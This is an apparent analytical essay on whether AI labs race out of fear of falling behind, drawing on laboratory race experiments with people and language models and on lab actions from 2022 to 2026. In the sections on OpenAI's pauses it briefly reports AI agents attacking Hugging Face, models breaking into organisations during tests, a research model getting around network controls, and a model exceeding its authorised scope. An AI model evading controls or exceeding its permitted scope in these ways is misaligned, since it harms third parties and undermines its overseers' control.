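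One observed speed would not be enough to measure the prize because, as Gan points out, a given research share fixes only the product of the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain and how much being early helps to win it. Labs put 50% into research if the prize makes up a quarter of the total and each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds by 1.16, but they also do so if the prize makes up three quarters and each month multiplies the odds by 1.05. To separate the two quantities, a study would need one change that affects the size of the market and another that affects how easily customers switch between labs.

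### People in a laboratory race

In an experiment, unlike in the industry, researchers choose what each player knows and can win. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race and saw their rival's choices and progress after every round.

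In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 unit each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whatever the other player does, choosing Unsafe earns 1.4 units more in that round. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tie.

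At the end, a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser does not face this risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time in a 10% condition that the researchers added later. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices.

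The findings about rivalry come from post hoc analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. It reaches statistical significance in only one of the two full regressions (*p* = 0.048 against 0.113), and even there it describes the case in which both players had just chosen Safe. Adding up that regression's coefficients gives the effect of being one step further ahead in all four cases:

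| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. This may be because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who would choose it anyway.

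The reflection problem appears here too. When a regression gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the effect of the rival's last choice shrinks from almost doubling the odds to raising them by about a third, and is no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.057). Both players may have been inclined to choose Unsafe, or they may have drawn each other into it early on, in which case the regression treats real influence as a feature of the pair.

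The payouts could also produce the pattern without any fear. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice gains a player 1.4 units. For a player who is certain to win, it also adds nearly 7 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 units, an average loss of about 7 units. A player who is certain to lose risks nothing. Someone who cared only about the payout would therefore play Safe when far ahead and Unsafe when far behind.

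### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had language models play the game and extended it to races between three, four or five companies. In the two-company version, the seven models they compared with people differed widely. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people.

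The larger races used GPT-5-nano and another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, each playing against copies of itself. In 180 races with 6,120 decisions, adding companies didn't steadily increase Unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payments per round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so these differences don't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

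Pham and colleagues also compared companies by position. In some races, the instructions gave each company's executive a personality, such as a strong willingness to take risks.

| Share of Unsafe choices in races with more than two companies | Leaders | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 84% | 85% | 87% |

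The first row looks like fear of falling behind, but the second shows the opposite pattern and the third shows almost no difference. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the same selection effect as in the human data, since a company that often plays Unsafe tends to become the leader. They didn't assign positions at random, so they can't rule this out. Personality mattered far more than position. Changing from the most cautious personality to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

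It is also unclear how well the players understood the race. In a separate check, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The two OpenAI models may do better or worse. Their play is evidence of how models respond to these instructions, but provides little evidence of how companies or their managers behave.

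The human experiment is more useful, and it supports copying better than it supports fear of falling behind. Neither experiment can test the strong form of the claim, because every race has a prize. In a typical race between people, the winner's 100 units far exceed the 9 to 18 that each player earns from the rounds themselves, so falling behind always means losing money. A player who picks Unsafe also goes faster, earns more immediately and accepts more danger, so a wish for speed looks the same as recklessness or greed. Since every player has a rival, the experiments don't measure how people would play alone.

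### The missing condition

Neither experiment includes a race in which players see who is ahead but gain nothing from being ahead. Suppose everyone receives a fixed payment, and in each round a player can take one step for free or pay 1 unit to take 1.5 steps. The screen shows both positions, and there is no prize and no setback. Anyone who pays for speed gets only a better place in the race, so the amount they spend shows how much they dislike being behind.

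Two people who start level may both go slowly forever because neither is behind, so the rival should be a computer program that goes fast in some races and slowly in others, chosen at random. This kind of shock to one competitor rarely happens in the industry. With no prize, a player who only wants to keep up will pay for speed only against the fast program, a player who cares only about winnings will never pay, and one who enjoys going fast will pay in both cases. Running the same races with a 100-unit prize would show whether a fast rival matters more when there is something to win, as it should if competition is an amplifier.

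A defender of the strong form could object that labs fear falling behind because they would lose staff and influence, not for its own sake. Another version of the game could account for this by penalizing players who are more than three steps behind and giving no reward for a lead. Two players who both go slowly would avoid the penalty completely, so it differs from a prize, though some would consider the two equivalent.

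Another version would put two people in a race with one fast program and withdraw the program after ten rounds. If the two people kept paying for speed, the race would have become self-sustaining, as in the middle form of the claim. If they drifted back to the free step, the race would have depended on the program throughout.

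## What labs did when a rival moved ahead or slowed down

Since 2022, AI labs have at times taken the lead, lost it or stopped training, often on publicly known dates. Researchers can't remove a real company from the race to see how the others respond. They can use these dates to check whether a lab changed its release speed or its development speed, though they can learn little from them about its motives.

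### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had similar technology. It had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, and PaLM, a language model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of the tests Google published, in April 2022. The public could not freely use either model. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the race caught Google unprepared despite what should have been a head start of several years.

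In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to its search business. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a lighter version of LaMDA. Google had already built LaMDA, so this was a change in how quickly it released its work. Development took longer to change. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December.

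A lab that only wanted to keep up would have reacted to ChatGPT as Google did, but Google wasn't clearly behind in capability. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, but nobody at Google could test it. GPT-3 had been on sale since 2020 without causing similar alarm. The difference with ChatGPT was demand, which the bank UBS estimated at 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google therefore learned at the same time that a rival had reached the market first and that the market was huge.

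The reaction also fits the commercial explanation, since Google had a large search business to protect.

Being behind at the frontier hasn't been enough to make Microsoft and Amazon hurry. Both still train their own models, but less vigorously than the leading labs. Siegler reports that their chief executives have said they can accept others leading, but adds that it is easy to say you don't care about the frontier when you aren't there. The two companies also own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they lose less by being behind than Google stood to lose in 2022.

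### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science and was far cheaper. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. DeepSeek's number excludes earlier research, and later analysts doubted the figure.

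A lab that fears falling behind should speed up when a rival draws level. A profit-seeking lab might instead invest less, because a head start earns less if a competitor gives away an equally good model. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, which suggests that investors feared something like this.

The labs and their backers didn't cut their spending after R1 appeared. Nvidia took in $44 billion from February to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same three months a year later, according to the market study. Some of this spending can't have been a response to R1. Microsoft announced on 3 January 2025, before R1 appeared, that it planned to spend $80 billion on data centres, and the Stargate venture went public the day after R1's release.

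Demand also grew. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Their share of the total fell from 64% to 23% because use of other models grew even faster. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technical than most. But if the pattern holds more widely, the market was growing even as the leading labs lost share, so their higher spending is not evidence that fear of rivals was driving them.

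There is better evidence that labs sped up releases in response to a rival. A week after R1 came out, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In August 2025, 28 weeks after R1, OpenAI released its first language models with downloadable weights since 2019. The market study also lists Google's downloadable Gemma models among the American responses, but Google had begun releasing those in February 2024.

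The pace of development did not obviously change after DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, four months before the release. If R1 made American labs develop faster, the effect was too small to see in the index, or something else offset it.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of model intelligence. About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash.

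In this apparent race, Anthropic and Google at most sped up the release of models they had already trained, since no lab can train a frontier model in a week. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep a reserve of finished models to release in response to rivals. According to the market study, the sequence is consistent with that strategy, but no public evidence confirms it.

Labs sometimes hold back finished models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a model withheld for safety is a reserve for answering rivals only if the company releases it when a rival catches up.

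Chance could also explain the timing. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed hands 17 times between the end of February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every 50 days. If new leaders arrived at random at that rate, one would appear in any given eight days about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out coincidence. Since people remember the launches that look like replies and forget the others, one well-timed launch is weak evidence that a lab was responding to a rival.

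Investors didn't treat Kimi K3 as a great threat to Anthropic. Over the three days around its release, MiniMax, a Chinese lab with a similar business, lost 17.1% of its market value. Futures tied to Anthropic's expected share price fell 1.8%, and those tied to OpenAI's fell 5.0%. These futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be unreliable, and other news moved markets on the same days. The prices are therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic had little commercial reason to rush out a reply.

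Within days of its model's success, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.

A rival's launch can also make AI as a whole look more valuable. Borri and colleagues ranked listed companies across the economy by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. Around frontier companies' model releases, the shares that followed it most closely outperformed those that followed it least closely by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for standard market patterns, the gap was 0.9%, which is only marginally significant. Releases of less advanced models had a weaker effect. A lab that speeds up after a rival's launch may therefore be responding to investors' higher hopes for AI as a whole. The study doesn't test this, because it covers investors' reactions, not labs' reactions.

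### GPT-4's long lead

A lab that only wants to keep up should ease off once it has a long lead. OpenAI had such a lead after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 125.8 that month and 126.9 in February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly took first place. The best score rose by about one point in almost a year, and it has since risen by about one point a month.

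The frontier advanced slowly in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, while Google and others were hurrying to catch up. Their effort brought them closer to GPT-4 but did not move the frontier. Someone who thinks competition alone explains the speed of development could reply that training takes a long time, so the haste of 2023 produced results only in 2024. That may be true of Claude 3 Opus, but it explains the later acceleration less well, because that owed much to OpenAI's new reasoning models.

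One piece of evidence suggests that OpenAI may have slowed down while it was ahead. In April 2023, Sam Altman said at an MIT event that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he was responding to an open letter that had called for a pause on training more powerful models, so he had a reason to sound unhurried.

But OpenAI seems to have been working on things the index doesn't measure. GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, cost a third as much as GPT-4 for input and half as much for output. In May 2023 OpenAI's researchers had also published a method of rewarding a model for each correct reasoning step, which in hindsight looks like preparation for o1.

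OpenAI was short of computing power. In November 2023 it stopped accepting new paying ChatGPT subscribers because it couldn't keep up with demand. Serving ChatGPT's users took chips that OpenAI could have used for training, so ChatGPT's popularity may have delayed the company's next model.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was preparing new models while short of chips, and that its comfortable lead made it less urgent to release a slightly better model. The index can't confirm this, because it would be equally flat if the leader had stopped work, had run out of chips or was halfway through a long project.

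### Seventeen changes of leader

After February 2024 the leading lab changed often and progress was much faster. Patent-race models, in which firms try hardest when they are nearly level, predict this pattern. But faster progress can also make the lead change more often.

Suppose three labs ignore one another, and each improves at 14 points a year and releases a new flagship model every five months. If their release dates are evenly spread, a new model comes out about every 50 days and is about 2 points better than the one before it. Each release takes the lead, so the lead changes hands 17 times in 28 months, as it did in reality. If the same labs made almost no progress, small differences in quality could keep their ranking the same for a year or more.

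Labs that race closely would also produce 17 changes, so the count doesn't distinguish the two cases. Releases that cluster after a rival's launch, after accounting for each lab's previous launches, would be better evidence of a reaction, but only of one in release speed.

### OpenAI stops twice

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its own development. Its statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributed the slowdown to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources to safety.

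OpenAI paused training for new products for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September.

Anthropic slowed some of its work in the same month. It halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had a separate reason to do so, because it had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. The timing would also fit two rivals matching each other. Siegler lists other motives that observers suggested for the lull, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control costs before selling shares.

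On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around the company's network controls, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the restart date. OpenAI later wrote, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The company made the decision without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

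Both pauses contradict the claim, taken literally, that no lab slows down alone, although an 11-day emergency stop is a much smaller concession than a planned slowdown. At the frontier's usual pace, 11 days of progress amounts to about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index, which is too little for an outsider to detect.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to go ahead. The decision shows that rivalry didn't override every other consideration, though OpenAI held back a release, not development. An agent that exceeds its instructions would also be hard to sell, so the decision may have made commercial sense.

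OpenAI has since made longer checks part of its routine. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company acknowledged in November that its safety cases slow its releases. A safety case is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough for the next step.

### What rivals did during the pauses

The calendar shows how launches continued while some training stopped.

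| Date in 2026 | Event | Speed affected |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | Development |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | Release |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause | Development |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Release |
| 28 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Release |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Development |
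| 7 October | Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 | Release |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models | Release |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus discloses a delay to its next training run | Development |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Release |

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* says the first week of October "did not look like a pause", even though the heads of these companies had just endorsed a slower race. But Anthropic must have trained the models it launched in late September before OpenAI paused on the 20th. The launch shows that OpenAI's pause didn't make Anthropic postpone finished products. It doesn't show whether Anthropic sped up or slowed down its next project.

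NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies in September. NDTV puts the figure for the big American labs at 10 to 12 or more, without giving a source. The American figure includes variants and special versions, so the two aren't comparable. They also don't show whether the Chinese labs were reacting to a rival, which would require counts for August and October as well.

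In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The release count is consistent with his view that Chinese companies would carry on, but it measures release speed, and a company can release many models that are all behind the frontier.

Google is the best candidate for a rival that took advantage of the pauses. It launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog repost and not a strong source. Google had other reasons to hurry, since Siegler reported in August that it had fallen behind again. The last of the four models, Gemini 4 Neon, was only a small improvement, so the launches are weak evidence about development speed.

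OpenAI also restarted training after its September pause before it said so publicly. The company had announced the pause by 25 September, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it disclosed the restart only on 23 October. For those 28 days, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought that OpenAI had stopped training its best models, and could have slowed down if it only wanted to keep up.

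### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic did slow down at about that time. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, it disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. On 30 November Amodei gave more details in an essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

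If Anthropic decided in October to pause pretraining, it may have believed that its main rival had stopped training. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley similarly suggests that Anthropic could wait without falling behind, because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems and new defences against copying seemed to be setting Chinese labs back. This would fit Anthropic's revised policy, which permits a pause when the company has a significant lead.

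Competition explains the later dates less well. Anthropic could have read on 23 October that OpenAI was training again, and Google launched new models over the following weeks. But on 30 November Amodei still planned to wait until January and was willing to wait longer. If Anthropic had only been matching its rivals, it should have moved the run forward again. It seems to have had at least some reason of its own for waiting, which may have been safety or a less creditable motive.

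A less admirable possibility is that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. However, dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, which is harder to explain as part of an ordinary training cycle.

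The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the run starts. It still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei also says Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That pause limits the speed of releases, and it came three weeks after the company launched two models.

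Whether a six-week delay is a large sacrifice depends on the measure. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But at the frontier's usual pace, it is only about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, less than the average step between successive leaders in the three-lab example. If the delay changes the order of the labs in 2027, the change will resemble many other changes in that order.

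Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay. If investors were forcing the pace, they might have fallen. But Tech Trenches points out that the shares were joining MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, so attentive investors already knew about it.

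In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to serve its mission. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable models. This should slow its research only slightly. If, for illustration, Anthropic trained such a model every three months and each one made research 10% faster than the last, using the older model for the first 14 days would slow research by about 1.4% on average. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every lab, which would slow research by 6 to 9% on the same assumptions.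 Anthropic has so far imposed only the shorter wait on itself, as one would expect from a company that will accept a small handicap alone but wants its rivals to share a larger one.

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's essay. It called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and for safeguards that labs must demonstrate before passing each capability threshold. It also decided to publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. Rivals could use the figures to learn things about OpenAI's development speed that release dates don't reveal. But perplexity depends on the test text, so labs could compare their speeds only if they agreed to use the same text.
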